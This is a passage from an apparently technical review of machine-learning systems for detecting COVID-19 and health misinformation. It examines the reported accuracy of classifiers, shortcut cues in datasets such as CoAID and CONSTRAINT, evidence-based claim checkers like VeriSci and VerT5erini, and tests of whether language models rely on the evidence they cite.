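Kolluri and colleagues' best classifier was a version of RoBERTa that another developer had already trained to detect fake news. They fine-tuned it further on CoAID alone, a 2020 collection of news articles and social media posts about COVID-19. The part of CoAID they describe has 1,896 items, 572 of them false. They also tried training on general fact-checks from PolitiFact, celebrity news from GossipCop, and several mixtures of these datasets.

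The researchers then built two large test sets of their own. Testing on these is stricter than the usual method of setting aside part of the training collection.

| Test set | Items labelled false | Items labelled true | Constant answer | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 (7,051 items) | 3,874 from Poynter's fact-check database | 3,177 from outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and the Associated Press | 54.9% | 96.55% |
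| January 2020–June 2022 (30,630 items) | 14,398 from Poynter's fact-check database | 16,232 from the BBC, Axios, CBS News and The Globe and Mail | 53.0% | 94.56% |

The discussion in the same paper gives 98% and 93%. About half of the items in each set are false, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time, and both results are far above that. But if only 5% of posts were false, a system with the error rate measured on the 2020 set would be wrong about roughly four of every ten posts it flagged as false.

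Accuracy depended heavily on the model and training data. An older type of neural network, also trained on CoAID, was 93% accurate on held-out CoAID items but only 75% accurate on the 2020 test set. A small network trained only on GossipCop was 42.6% accurate, which is worse than always answering "false".

### What the crowd votes added

Kolluri and colleagues also paid 756 people in the United States to judge the items in the 2020 set. They collected 31,441 votes, usually three to seven per item, and the majority vote matched the label about 73% of the time. Voters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One headline said a British vaccine had provoked an immune response in its first human studies. It was labeled "true", but all three people who saw it called it false.

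The researchers then took a weighted average of each model's probability and the share of "true" votes. They report a best accuracy of 99.1%, with a weight of 0.9 for the model and 0.1 for the votes. One of the models that reached this figure was the network trained on GossipCop, which had scored 42.6% on its own.

That jump is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With a weight of 0.1, votes can change a verdict only when the model's probability is between about 0.44 and 0.56. When the model and the majority of voters are both wrong, the blend is wrong too. Kolluri and colleagues report that their models agreed with the voters on 39% to 70% of items. If the model is right on 42.6% of items, the voters are right on 73%, and they agree on at least 39%, both must be wrong on at least 12%, so the blend's accuracy could not exceed 88%. Unless the reported range leaves out this model,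 at least one of the published figures is wrong.

Kolluri and colleagues got a more believable result from a simpler combination, keeping only the items on which the model and the voters agreed. For the best model, that left 4,906 of the 7,051 items, with an accuracy of 98.59%. This is 2 points better than the model alone, but it leaves 30% of the items without a verdict.

### Detecting falsehood or detecting the source

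The labels in both test sets depend on where an item came from. Kolluri and colleagues took the false items from Poynter's database, counting every rating except two "correct" ones as false. They labelled the news articles true because they considered the outlets reliable, without checking each article. A classifier could therefore score well by distinguishing entries in a fact-check database from newspaper headlines.

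The ten example items in the paper suggest that true and false items may be easy to tell apart. One of the five false items reads "This video shows a woman eating a bat soup in Wuhan", and three others also describe a photo, a video or a scene. The five true items include "3M brings on another lobbying firm", a preview of a cricket match between England and Ireland, and a headline that ends with the word "Reuters". A rule that calls an item false if it mentions a photo, a video or a scene would get nine of the ten right. A rule fitted to ten examples is weak evidence, but this one requires no medical knowledge, and most of the true items make no checkable health claim.

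There are two good replies to this argument. The classifier learned from CoAID, not from Poynter's entries, so it cannot simply have memorised how those entries look. The true items in the two test sets also came from mostly different outlets, yet accuracy fell by only 2 points, so the classifier probably did not rely on the names or house styles of particular outlets. It could still have relied on broader differences between professional headlines and everything else, because Kolluri and colleagues say they labelled true items by a method similar to those used for CoAID and ReCOVery, another COVID-19 news dataset. In addition, the false items in both test sets came from the same database.

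Kolluri and colleagues present the change of outlets as a test of generalisation. They list limitations including the small number of votes per item and the few Poynter items with ratings such as "half true", but they do not mention the possibility that the classifier detects sources. Testing this possibility directly would require true and false items from the same source. Poynter's database had only two items rated "correct", too few for such a test.

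Other studies provide indirect evidence. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) showed that news classifiers can do well by memorising each website's label when the same sites appear in training and testing. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in CoAID itself by training a simple classifier on only the dataset's 40 most frequent words, excluding function words such as "the". The classifier predicted CoAID's labels so much better than chance that the researchers advise caution when training and testing on the dataset.

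With no training on CoAID's labels, GPT-4 judged the dataset's claims with an F1 of 60% without web search and 62% with it, whereas trained classifiers reach about 96%. Many of the claims are too vague to check, which puts GPT-4 at some disadvantage. But trained classifiers have to judge the same vague claims, so their much higher scores suggest that they use regularities in the dataset that a reader judging each claim on its merits would not have.

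A source cue has some practical value, because a headline from a news agency is more likely to be true than an anonymous rumour. But it fails on the cases that matter most to a fact-checker, such as a false claim written like a news report or a true claim in a clumsily written post.

### Fifteen models, each tested at home

Testing many models on many datasets can show whether high accuracy is typical. Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 15 models on each of five datasets in *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*. The scores are macro-F1.

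| Dataset | What the labels record | Lowest and highest of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| CoAID (news articles only) | true or false | 0.88–0.96 |
| ReCOVery (news articles only) | reliable or unreliable | 0.75–0.91 |
| COVID19FN (news items from Poynter) | true or false | 0.40–0.83 |
| COVID-CQ (tweets about drug treatments) | for, against or neutral | 0.61–0.78 |
| CMU-MisCov19 (tweets) | 17 categories | 0.30–0.58 |

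The best scores range from 0.58 to 0.96 across the datasets, partly because choosing among 17 categories is harder than choosing between two. COVID-CQ records a tweet's position on a treatment, not whether the tweet is true.

No model scored highest on every dataset. CT-BERT, which was trained on tweets about COVID-19, scored highest on CMU-MisCov19 and lowest on COVID19FN. Wahle and colleagues also gave three general models additional training on scientific papers about the coronavirus. This raised RoBERTa's score on ReCOVery from 0.81 to 0.91 but lowered its score on CMU-MisCov19 from 0.53 to 0.40. The researchers conclude that prior training on COVID-19 text gives no general advantage.

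Despite the paper's title, these results don't show whether a classifier works on new kinds of data. Wahle and colleagues trained each classifier on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, so any shortcut in the training part would also be present in the test part.

### What happens on someone else's data

A cross-dataset test removes that advantage. In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the 10,700 posts and articles of CONSTRAINT, a dataset made for a 2021 contest, and tested them on tweets that other researchers had labelled. In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) trained a classifier on each of nine COVID-19 datasets and tested it on all nine. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio,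 Bondielli and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods on ten datasets. One of the ten, Infodemic, has about 10,600 posts about COVID-19, and the others cover subjects such as politics, celebrities and the war in Syria.

All scores below are forms of F1. The average over nine training sets is a calculation from Suprem and Pu's results.

| Study | Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
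| Bang and colleagues | CONSTRAINT | 98% | 34% |
| Suprem and Pu | CoAID | 97% | 47% to 79% |
| Suprem and Pu | average over nine training sets | 86% | 55% |
| Dell'Oglio and colleagues (BERT) | Infodemic | 97% | averages of 46% and 49% on two groups |

High scores on CONSTRAINT are common. Bang and colleagues cite a classifier based on word counts alone that scored 93%, only 5 points below their best model. The most frequent words in CONSTRAINT's true posts include "cases", "tests", "states", "deaths" and "total", which suggests that many report daily figures. Such posts are easy to tell apart from rumours. *Identifying COVID-19 Fake News in Social Media* (Raha, Indurthi and colleagues, 2021) reports second place on a COVID-19 leaderboard with an F1 of 98.64%, only 0.05 points behind the winner.

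The second test set used by Bang and colleagues has 200 tweets, of which 28 are false. Their fully trained classifier caught nearly all of the false tweets, but it also marked about 80% of the true ones as false. Of the tweets it flagged, 17% were false, compared with 14% of the whole set. Always answering "true" would have been right 86% of the time. Fine-tuning on CONSTRAINT lowered the model's score on this set from 46% to 34%. Training formulas designed to tolerate wrong labels raised it to 38% at best.

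Bang and colleagues had more success by discarding most of the training data. They estimated how much each training post helped or hurt by comparing a part of the network that had learned from the post with a part that had not. Keeping only the 64 most helpful of the 6,420 posts raised the score on the other tweets to 54%, but lowered the score on CONSTRAINT to 88%. They chose the posts using 60 labelled tweets from the second dataset, and an operator facing a new kind of misinformation might not have such labelled examples.

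Suprem and Pu's results for CoAID are the most relevant to the 96.55% reported by Kolluri and colleagues, who trained on the same dataset. Both studies tested their classifiers on data from outside CoAID, but scores were much lower on Suprem and Pu's eight other datasets, averaging about 60%. The two studies used different versions of BERT, which may explain some of the gap. A more likely reason for most of it is that Kolluri and colleagues labelled their true items in much the same way as CoAID's developers had, while the eight datasets vary more.

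A classifier can fail when only the format of the text changes. One that Suprem and Pu trained on article titles scored 95% on other titles but 43% on articles from the same collection. To limit such failures, they grouped the training items into clusters and withheld the classifier's verdict on a new item if it differed from the label of the nearest cluster. For the CoAID classifier, the score rose from 79% to 94% on one set of articles but fell from 58% to 55% on another. Someone still has to check the items without a verdict.

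More varied training data helps somewhat. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on the nine other datasets together, it scored 60% on Infodemic, compared with 97% when they trained it on Infodemic itself. Qwen3-32B, a chatbot-type model that they gave instructions but no training examples, scored 83% on the same test.

Not all of these drops are evidence of shortcuts. Dell'Oglio and colleagues point out that their datasets differ in topic, period, format and the definition of "fake", and that their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences. Some of the datasets count satire as real, so a classifier may correctly apply the definition it learned from one dataset and still score lower on another that defines "fake" differently.

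Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, isolated the effect of shortcuts by rearranging items within a dataset. In one experiment, most false items in the training set had one emotional tone and most true items had the other, and the test set reversed this pairing. The accuracy of a classifier that judges content should hardly change. On Pheme, a dataset of rumours, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 90% with a random training sample to 31% with the rearranged one. Similar tests with writing style, topic and perplexity also produced large drops on many datasets. On AntiVax, a set of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, accuracy never fell by more than about 6 points. Shortcuts are therefore a common risk, but some datasets contain more reliable clues than others.

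### Audits of the datasets

The word test on CoAID was part of a larger audit in which Thibault and colleagues collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 of them more closely, 36 with short claims and nine with longer texts. In six of the claim datasets, including CoAID and the multilingual COVID-19 dataset MM-COVID, a few frequent words predicted the labels too well. In TruthSeeker2023, a set of political tweets, the words "vaccines", "immunity" and "pfizer" consistently appeared with the label "false", so a classifier trained on it could learn to label any text that mentions vaccines as false.

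Dates can provide a similar shortcut. If researchers collect false posts in one month and true ones in another, a classifier can guess the label from mentions of each month's events. CoAID passed a check for this shortcut, but several other datasets failed, and most datasets have no dates.

The most widespread problem was that many claims are impossible to check as written. One example from the audit is "The senator said the earth is flat," which nobody can check without knowing which senator. Eight expert annotators judged 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and all of them found at least half impossible to assess without searching for more information. In CoAID, FakeCovid, COVID-Fact and Check-COVID, more than a quarter of the claims may be impossible to assess even with a web search. A classifier that labels nearly all the claims in such a dataset correctly without search must often be relying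 on something other than the facts of the claim.

Poor labels can also lower a good system's score. Thibault and colleagues reviewed 70 cases from MM-COVID in which GPT-4, with web search, had contradicted the label. The reviewers agreed that its reasoning was valid in 39 cases and invalid in 3. GPT-4's score of about 60% on CoAID may therefore understate how well it judged the claims.

Some of these problems are easy to find. Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 random items that a system got right and 25 that it got wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest using different websites and dates for the training and test data, and running a very simple model to see how easy a dataset is. The 93% that a model based on word counts reaches on CONSTRAINT should prompt a closer look.

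### The same tests in 2026, and falsehoods written by AI

Researchers still report high accuracy on these datasets. In January 2026, Malek, Griffin and colleagues reported in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models* that a fine-tuned BERT was 98% accurate. They combined the CONSTRAINT data, which they call the AAAI 2021 competition dataset, with another early COVID-19 dataset and set aside 17% of the items for testing. Bang and colleagues had achieved similar accuracy on CONSTRAINT alone five years earlier, but their classifier then failed on other tweets. Malek and colleagues say they did not test their system on live social media.

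The system then sorts each flagged text into one of 13 themes and displays a prepared message. For home remedies, the message warns that the text may contain misinformation about preventing or treating COVID-19 at home. It gives no evidence about the specific claim, so readers could not use it to tell when the system had flagged a true post by mistake.

Malek and colleagues also tested the classifier on 500 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation written by AI. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on human-written posts did worse on such texts, which tend to be more formal and can resemble announcements from health agencies. The new classifier made 15 errors, compared with 27 for an earlier one. The paper calls these errors false positives, but they appear to be misinformation that the classifier missed. Malek and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on both formal and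 informal language. Because all 500 texts were false, the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that labeled everything false would have had a perfect score.

A classifier's accuracy on AI-written text depends partly on how such text is distributed in its training data. Wan and colleagues used a language model to reword true and false items without changing their meaning. Training and testing classifiers on the reworded items changed accuracy only slightly. But when each type of rewording was paired with one label in training and the opposite label in testing, BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78% to 17%. Models that received instructions instead of training lost at most about 4 points in the same test, but their accuracy started at only 54% to 59%.

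If a training set includes AI-written falsehoods but no AI-written true texts, the classifier may learn to treat machine-like wording as a sign of falsehood. It would then flag accurate health advice that someone had drafted with a chatbot. Classifiers that need no search are attractive partly because checking is expensive. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that checking AI-written misinformation with AI agents cost between 3 and 169 times as much as producing it.

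## Checking claims against scientific papers

Evidence-based systems search the scientific literature and return the sentences behind each verdict, so readers can check the evidence. A classifier that judges a post by its wording gives them no reason to believe its verdict. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) present SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 biomedical claims, and VeriSci, a system they built to check them. They say they wanted to help researchers make sense of findings, not to counter disinformation.

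### Four steps from claim to verdict

To test VeriSci on COVID-19, Wadden and colleagues asked a medical student to write 36 claims about the disease. One claim was that coronavirus patients had responded well to treatment with lopinavir/ritonavir, a pair of HIV drugs.

VeriSci first searches for relevant abstracts in CORD-19, the collection of coronavirus papers that the perplexity method also used. It ranks them by TF-IDF and keeps the top few (three in the SciFact tests). It searches abstracts rather than whole papers because annotators often disagreed in earlier attempts to annotate whole papers, and because the abstract contained the evidence in more than 60% of cases.

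Next, a language model reads each sentence of an abstract together with the claim and scores how likely the sentence is to be evidence. VeriSci keeps the sentences that score above a threshold. For the claim about the HIV drugs, it kept one sentence reporting that coronavirus levels fell significantly after treatment and another, from a different abstract, reporting that repurposed drugs such as these had failed to cure infected patients.

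A second model then takes the claim and the chosen sentences and gives a probability to each of three verdicts: supported, refuted and NEI. The most probable verdict was "supported" for the first abstract and "refuted" for the second. The first verdict depends on the assumption, not stated in the abstract, that less virus means a better clinical response. Wadden and colleagues count this as background knowledge that a good system needs. A stricter reader might answer NEI, since a drug can reduce the amount of virus without helping the patient recover.

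The last step is to combine the verdicts, and VeriSci leaves it to the user. Wadden and colleagues explain that a single verdict on a scientific claim would require a systematic review by a team of experts. Developers who want a single verdict anyway can call a claim supported if any abstract supports it, take a majority vote, or have another language model weigh the evidence.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into short statements and checks each one against an abstract. A small model estimates the probability that the abstract supports the statement. The system labels the statement supported at 0.80 or above and refuted at 0.25 or below, and searches trusted websites when the probability falls in between. A larger model then judges the whole claim. The rule for combining the results matters a good deal. On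 300 biomedical claims, replacing the larger model with a majority vote lowered F1 from 66.7% to 52.1%, while removing the web search lowered it only to 62.0%. Majority voting probably does badly because it gives every statement equal weight, so two trivial true statements can outvote a false one that is the main point of the claim.

The lower threshold is questionable because the system may label a statement "refuted" when the abstract never mentions it. Such an abstract supports the statement no more than one that contradicts it.

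### VerT5erini's results on COVID-19 claims

VeriSci had an F1 of 46.5% on the SciFact test set, counting an abstract as correct only if both the verdict and the chosen sentences were right. F1 rose to 72.7% when Wadden and colleagues gave it the right abstracts, and to 83.3% when they also gave it the right sentences. Most of the errors therefore came from finding the evidence. Even with the right abstracts, VeriSci had trouble with numbers, cause and effect, and specialist vocabulary. For example, it failed on a claim about fruit flies because the abstract used the name *Drosophila*.

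Later in 2020, Pradeep, Ma and colleagues rebuilt all three components around T5, a larger language model, and raised F1 from 46.5% to 62.7% (*Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI*). They then tested their system, VerT5erini, on COVID-19 claims without further training. It returned plausible evidence for 30 of the medical student's 36 claims, compared with 23 for VeriSci. The standard was lenient, since a result counted as plausible if at least half of its abstracts had reasonable sentences and labels.

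VerT5erini also correctly judged 111 (78.2%) of the 142 scientific claims that Lee and colleagues had used to test perplexity. The perplexity method got 107 right, and calling every claim false would have got 101. The two systems differed more in how often they called true claims false. The perplexity method did this for about 20 of the 41 true claims. VerT5erini's published scores are slightly inconsistent, but they imply that it did so for between 10 and 16.

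Some of VerT5erini's correct verdicts involved no evidence. The test set has only two labels and counts unverifiable claims as "false", so Pradeep and colleagues converted "not enough information" verdicts to "refuted" and also refuted any claim for which the system found nothing. The system thus correctly rejected the claim that Bill Gates caused COVID-19 infections, a subject that biomedical papers do not discuss. If its search had never found anything, it would have refuted every claim and scored 71.1% on this set. On ordinary posts, where most claims are true, the same rule would label a true claim false whenever the search found nothing.

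A refutation could also depend on a single study. VerT5erini refuted the claim that 10.5% of household members and close contacts catch the virus because one abstract gave a figure of 13.8% (confidence interval 11.1% to 17.0%). Researchers studying another city, or defining contacts differently, could easily have found 10.5%.

### Where the test claims come from

The datasets behind such results differ most in the origin of their false claims.

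| Dataset | Size | Origin of the claims | Evidence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 1,409 claims | Experts and students rewrote sentences from papers; an expert in language processing then reversed some of them | 5,183 abstracts | supported, refuted, NEI |
| HealthVer | 14,330 claim–evidence pairs | Real claims about COVID-19 | Scientific articles | supported, refuted, NEI |
| Check-COVID | 1,504 claims | Journalists wrote some and annotators the rest | Sentences from journal articles | supported, refuted, NEI |
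| PUBHEALTH | 11,832 claims | Fact-checking sites and health news | Documents that the fact-checkers used | taken from fact-checkers' ratings |

(PUBHEALTH is the collection by Kotonya and Toni.)

Annotators wrote claims for SciFact by reading a sentence in which one paper cites another and restating the finding. Claims written this way are usually true, so Wadden and colleagues had an expert write opposites of some of them, avoiding obvious words such as "not". This seems to have prevented the wording shortcuts that inflate the scores of COVID-19 classifiers. A model given only the claims was 44.5% accurate, compared with about 43% for always giving the most common label. However, reversed findings from molecular biology look little like the health myths that people share.

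COVID-Fact has a similar limitation. Its true claims come from a strictly moderated Reddit forum where users link to their sources, but its developers generated the false claims from the true ones (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022, *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*). People really made the refuted claims in HealthVer, which makes the dataset harder than most, according to *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024). Real claims are also messier, and a passage often supports or refutes only part of a claim. PUBHEALTH has real claims too, but nobody has annotated which of its documents support or refute them.

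### The empty evidence field

A model can do well on SciFact without reading any evidence if researchers prepare the data carelessly. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (June 2026), Gaurav Kumar fine-tuned three small chatbot-type models and BioLinkBERT, a biomedical variant of BERT, on 1,008 examples from SciFact. Each example contained a claim, the sentences annotators had marked as evidence, and a label.

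Annotators had marked no sentences for NEI claims, so the evidence field was empty in all 243 NEI training examples and in no others. A model could therefore identify NEI claims from the empty field alone, and all four models scored an F1 of 100% on that class.

Kumar calls this an unreported flaw in SciFact, but it would be fairer to call it a flaw in one way of using SciFact. Wadden and colleagues and Pradeep and colleagues had both avoided it in 2020 by filling the field for NEI claims with real sentences from the cited abstracts. With this method, F1 on the same 112 NEI test examples was 83% for VeriSci and 89% for VerT5erini.

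Models can't use that shortcut on HealthVer, because its "not enough information" (NEI) examples come with relevant but inconclusive passages. When Kumar tested the SciFact-trained models on HealthVer, their macro-F1 fell from 86–88% to 32–44%. BioLinkBERT did worst. It labelled 647 of HealthVer's 727 NEI examples "supported", 79 "refuted" and only one NEI.

Kumar's main result is that a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, beats OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and GPT-5 on SciFact and costs far less to run. It ranks higher because of the free marks for NEI. The third column below leaves out those marks by averaging each model's F1 on supported and refuted claims.

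| Model | SciFact: macro-F1, three verdicts | SciFact: average without NEI | HealthVer: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on SciFact | 88.4% | 82.6% | 44.4% |
| BioLinkBERT, trained on SciFact | 87.5% | 81.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on SciFact | 86.8% | 80.2% | 43.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, trained on SciFact | 86.4% | 79.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, no training examples | 85.6% | 87.3% | 53.2% |
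| GPT-5, no training examples | 77.9% | 82.1% | 42.4% |

Without NEI, GPT-4o moves from fifth place to first and GPT-5 from last to third. This comparison still favors the fine-tuned models, because a model that never labels an NEI claim as supported or refuted also makes fewer errors in those two classes. Mistral-7B's original lead over GPT-4o was also small. Mistral was right and GPT-4o wrong on 48 of the 450 examples, and the reverse was true on 40. A difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.46).

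Kumar ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of what the model can do. GPT-5 had the highest F1 of any model on refuted claims, 89.1%, but it labeled too many supported claims NEI. Kumar attributes this to over-cautious training but did not test whether more reasoning would have helped.

Some of GPT-4o's errors are debatable too. Given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and an empty evidence field, it answered "refuted". The claim is false, since doctors prescribe statins to lower cholesterol, but its answer counts as an error because the label is NEI. Mistral answered NEI. The better answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the evidence shows or whether the claim is true.

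Kumar also trained the models on 1,008 HealthVer examples, tested them on SciFact, and concluded that training on sound data teaches reasoning that carries over to other datasets. Mistral's macro-F1 was higher on SciFact (69.3%) than on HealthVer (65.2%), but Phi-3-mini's was 6 points lower, BioLinkBERT's 9 and Qwen's 16. The SciFact test also still had empty fields, for which NEI is the natural answer. More training data had a clearer effect. BioLinkBERT's score on HealthVer rose from 62.4% to 81.9% when it was trained on all 10,590 HealthVer training examples instead of 1,008.

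### When the search returns the wrong papers

Kumar gave every model the annotated evidence, but a system in use has to find its own. In August 2026, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues tested the search for evidence and the verdict together on four datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*. Only SciFact is biomedical, but health fact-checkers also face the problem posed by ClimateCheck, where the claims are informal social media posts about the climate and the evidence is scattered across 394,269 scientific abstracts.

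The best system on SciFact was SANCTUARY, which had come second in a 2025 fact-checking contest. Its macro-F1 was 0.70 on SciFact, but on ClimateCheck it was 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. A classifier that used only word counts from each ClimateCheck claim, with no evidence, scored 0.59. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on ClimateCheck and SANCTUARY was not, and it may well have exploited shortcuts. Even so, SANCTUARY's ClimateCheck score is poor for a system that uses evidence.

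Giving a model bad evidence can be worse than giving it none. Usmanova and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same claims alone, with passages from a TF-IDF search, and with passages that human annotators had chosen. One of the test's two datasets, AVeriTeC, contains real claims from fact-checking sites.

| Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy | Claim only | Searched evidence | Annotated evidence |
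|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (63 claims) | 81.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% |
| ClimateCheck (55 claims) | 69.1% | 60.0% | 70.9% |

The samples are small, but a fall from 81% to 38% is too large to be chance. Part of the fall may reflect correct behaviour, because a model that goes by the evidence should answer NEI when the passages are irrelevant, but the test counts that answer as wrong if the claim's label is "refuted". A second search for evidence on the claims that needed it raised accuracy on AVeriTeC only to 47.6%.

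In a separate test with two Llama models from Meta, replacing the evidence found by search with annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across the four datasets. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck and that improving it would help more than using a stronger model to reach the verdict.

Their own search was weak, however, at least on SciFact, where it found 22% of the relevant abstracts among its first five results. Pradeep and colleagues found 69% there among the first three using TF-IDF in 2020, and T5 raised that to 86%. The two studies split the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. So the 18 to 19 points that annotated evidence added on SciFact are probably more than a developer with a good search engine could still gain.

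Usmanova and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences of less than about 5 points on these datasets. They had two Claude models review 40 verdicts that the tests had marked wrong, and both models judged 38% of these cases to be labelling mistakes or open to debate.

### Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

Claude's 81% on AVeriTeC without evidence suggests that a model may already have the answer from its training and not rely on the passages it cites. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (September 2026) tested for this by deleting the evidence. A model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers remove those sentences and ask again, four times in all. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer NEI.

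They used four datasets, including the supported and refuted claims in Check-COVID, and left out claims labelled NEI. The last two columns below show how much of each model's original accuracy remained after the deletions. Lower values are better, because a correct verdict without evidence suggests that the model did not depend on it.

| Model on Check-COVID | Accuracy with all evidence | Remaining after first deletion | Remaining after fourth deletion |
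|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 34% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 55% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9% | 91% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with deletions | 88.9% | 7% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the Llama model more accurate, but its verdicts barely depended on the evidence. This was probably because it had trained only on claims with their evidence present, so NEI was never the right answer. Deng and colleagues fixed this by training on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the true verdict and once with the evidence deleted and the verdict NEI. They also used other language models to find evidence that the annotators had missed.

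They conclude that models without this training rely more on what they learned earlier than on the evidence in front of them. The Check-COVID results are less clear, because a scientific document often states its main finding more than once, so after the first deletion a model may correctly cite another sentence. That would explain why the two models without fine-tuning kept a third to a half of their accuracy after one deletion and almost none after four. The ordinarily fine-tuned model, which kept 82%, is a much better example of a model ignoring the evidence.

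Training with deletions lowered accuracy by 2 points on Check-COVID and by 10 on Climate-FEVER compared with the same training without them, presumably because the model became more likely to answer NEI. That loss may be acceptable for health claims, since what a model learned in training can be out of date.

### Falsehoods that no paper refutes

All these systems need a document that contradicts the false claim, but Glockner, Hou and Gurevych argue that there often isn't one for real misinformation. Their example is a claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers investigated, nobody had reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to its source, where they found that it was based on the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil taken from shark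 livers.

To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues examined how fact-checkers had handled 100 false or misleading claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on material such as doctored images or scam websites. Of the other 75, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 (27%) with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49 (65%), they had to know where the claim came from to show that its reasoning was faulty or that its source, such as a satirical article, was unreliable. In most of the remaining cases, they found no trustworthy evidence for the claim.

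A system that sees only the text of a claim can at best copy the first method. This limit tends not to show up in tests on existing datasets. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found none that combined real misinformation with evidence that was sufficient to refute it and available before a fact-checker had checked the claim. SciFact and COVID-Fact have sufficient evidence but artificial false claims, while HealthVer and PUBHEALTH have real claims but, by this standard, insufficient evidence.

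Other datasets include the fact-checkers' own conclusions among the evidence. In MultiFC, a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, an automatic search found this leaked evidence for 70% of the false claims. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims, and the model's macro-F1 was 60% on test claims with leaked evidence and 26% on the others. Such a system would help little with a new rumour that nobody has fact-checked yet.

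Health claims may be easier to refute directly than the claims in this sample, which came from two general fact-checking sites and were often political. A good trial can show that a remedy doesn't cure a disease, regardless of where the claim came from. But medical experts found no conclusive evidence either way for more than half of the everyday health claims in HealthFC.

A system can also label a claim "not enough information" (NEI) and pass it to a person. This verdict is correct when no evidence exists, but it doesn't correct the falsehood. A leak is a problem only in a test meant to measure performance on new claims. Glockner and colleagues recommend using existing fact-checks to catch later copies of a rumour.

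### Real papers that people misrepresent

Searching the literature can even backfire when a false claim cites a real study. For example, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 cited a study which found that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced coronavirus infection. But that study tested chloroquine on cells in a laboratory, against the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. A system that matched the claim to the study's sentence about reduced infection could easily return "supported".

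*Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects 184 arguments of this kind from HealthFeedback, a site where scientists help review health claims. Most concern COVID-19. For each argument, annotators wrote down what the study found, which details of the study the claim ignores, and the false assumptions needed to get from the finding to the claim. The hydroxychloroquine argument depends on two such assumptions: that a drug that works in cells also works in people, and that the two viruses respond to it in the same way. The average argument depends on 2.4.

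The researchers then gave language models the claim, the finding and one ignored detail at a time. The model had to state the false assumption and classify it as one of nine types of fallacy. GPT-4 chose the right type for 32% of the details. It got at least one right in 57% of the arguments, compared with 42% for Llama 2 and 26% for random guessing. Glockner and colleagues assume that one correctly identified fallacy is enough to reject a claim.

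These scores may understate how useful GPT-4's answers were, because the types overlap and even trained annotators often disagreed about them. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that up to 87% of the assumptions GPT-4 wrote explained the faulty step, although it attached the right type to only about half. Llama 2 often just repeated parts of its input. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better.

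The task was easier than real fact-checking. The models received short summaries based on the fact-checkers' articles, so they did not have to find or read the study. They may also have seen some of those articles in training. Above all, every claim in Missci is false, and the models only had to explain what was wrong. So the experiment could not measure how often they would find a fallacy in a sound argument, and any careful study has limitations that a model could mistake for fallacies.

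## Chatbots asked to judge health claims

A general-purpose chatbot can judge a health claim without labelled training claims or a purpose-built search system. The user types in the claim with an instruction, known as a prompt. This is far easier than building a fact-checker, but it is often unclear what a number in the chatbot's reply means, or whether the model assessed the claim or only reproduced an existing fact-check.

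### Getting a score from a chatbot

The simplest prompt gives the model a claim, such as the invented "zinc tablets cure COVID-19", and tells it to answer "true" or "false". This produces a verdict but no score. A prompt can also ask for a truthfulness rating from 0 to 100. Subtracting that rating from 100 gives a falseness score, so a truthfulness of 10 corresponds to a falseness of 90.

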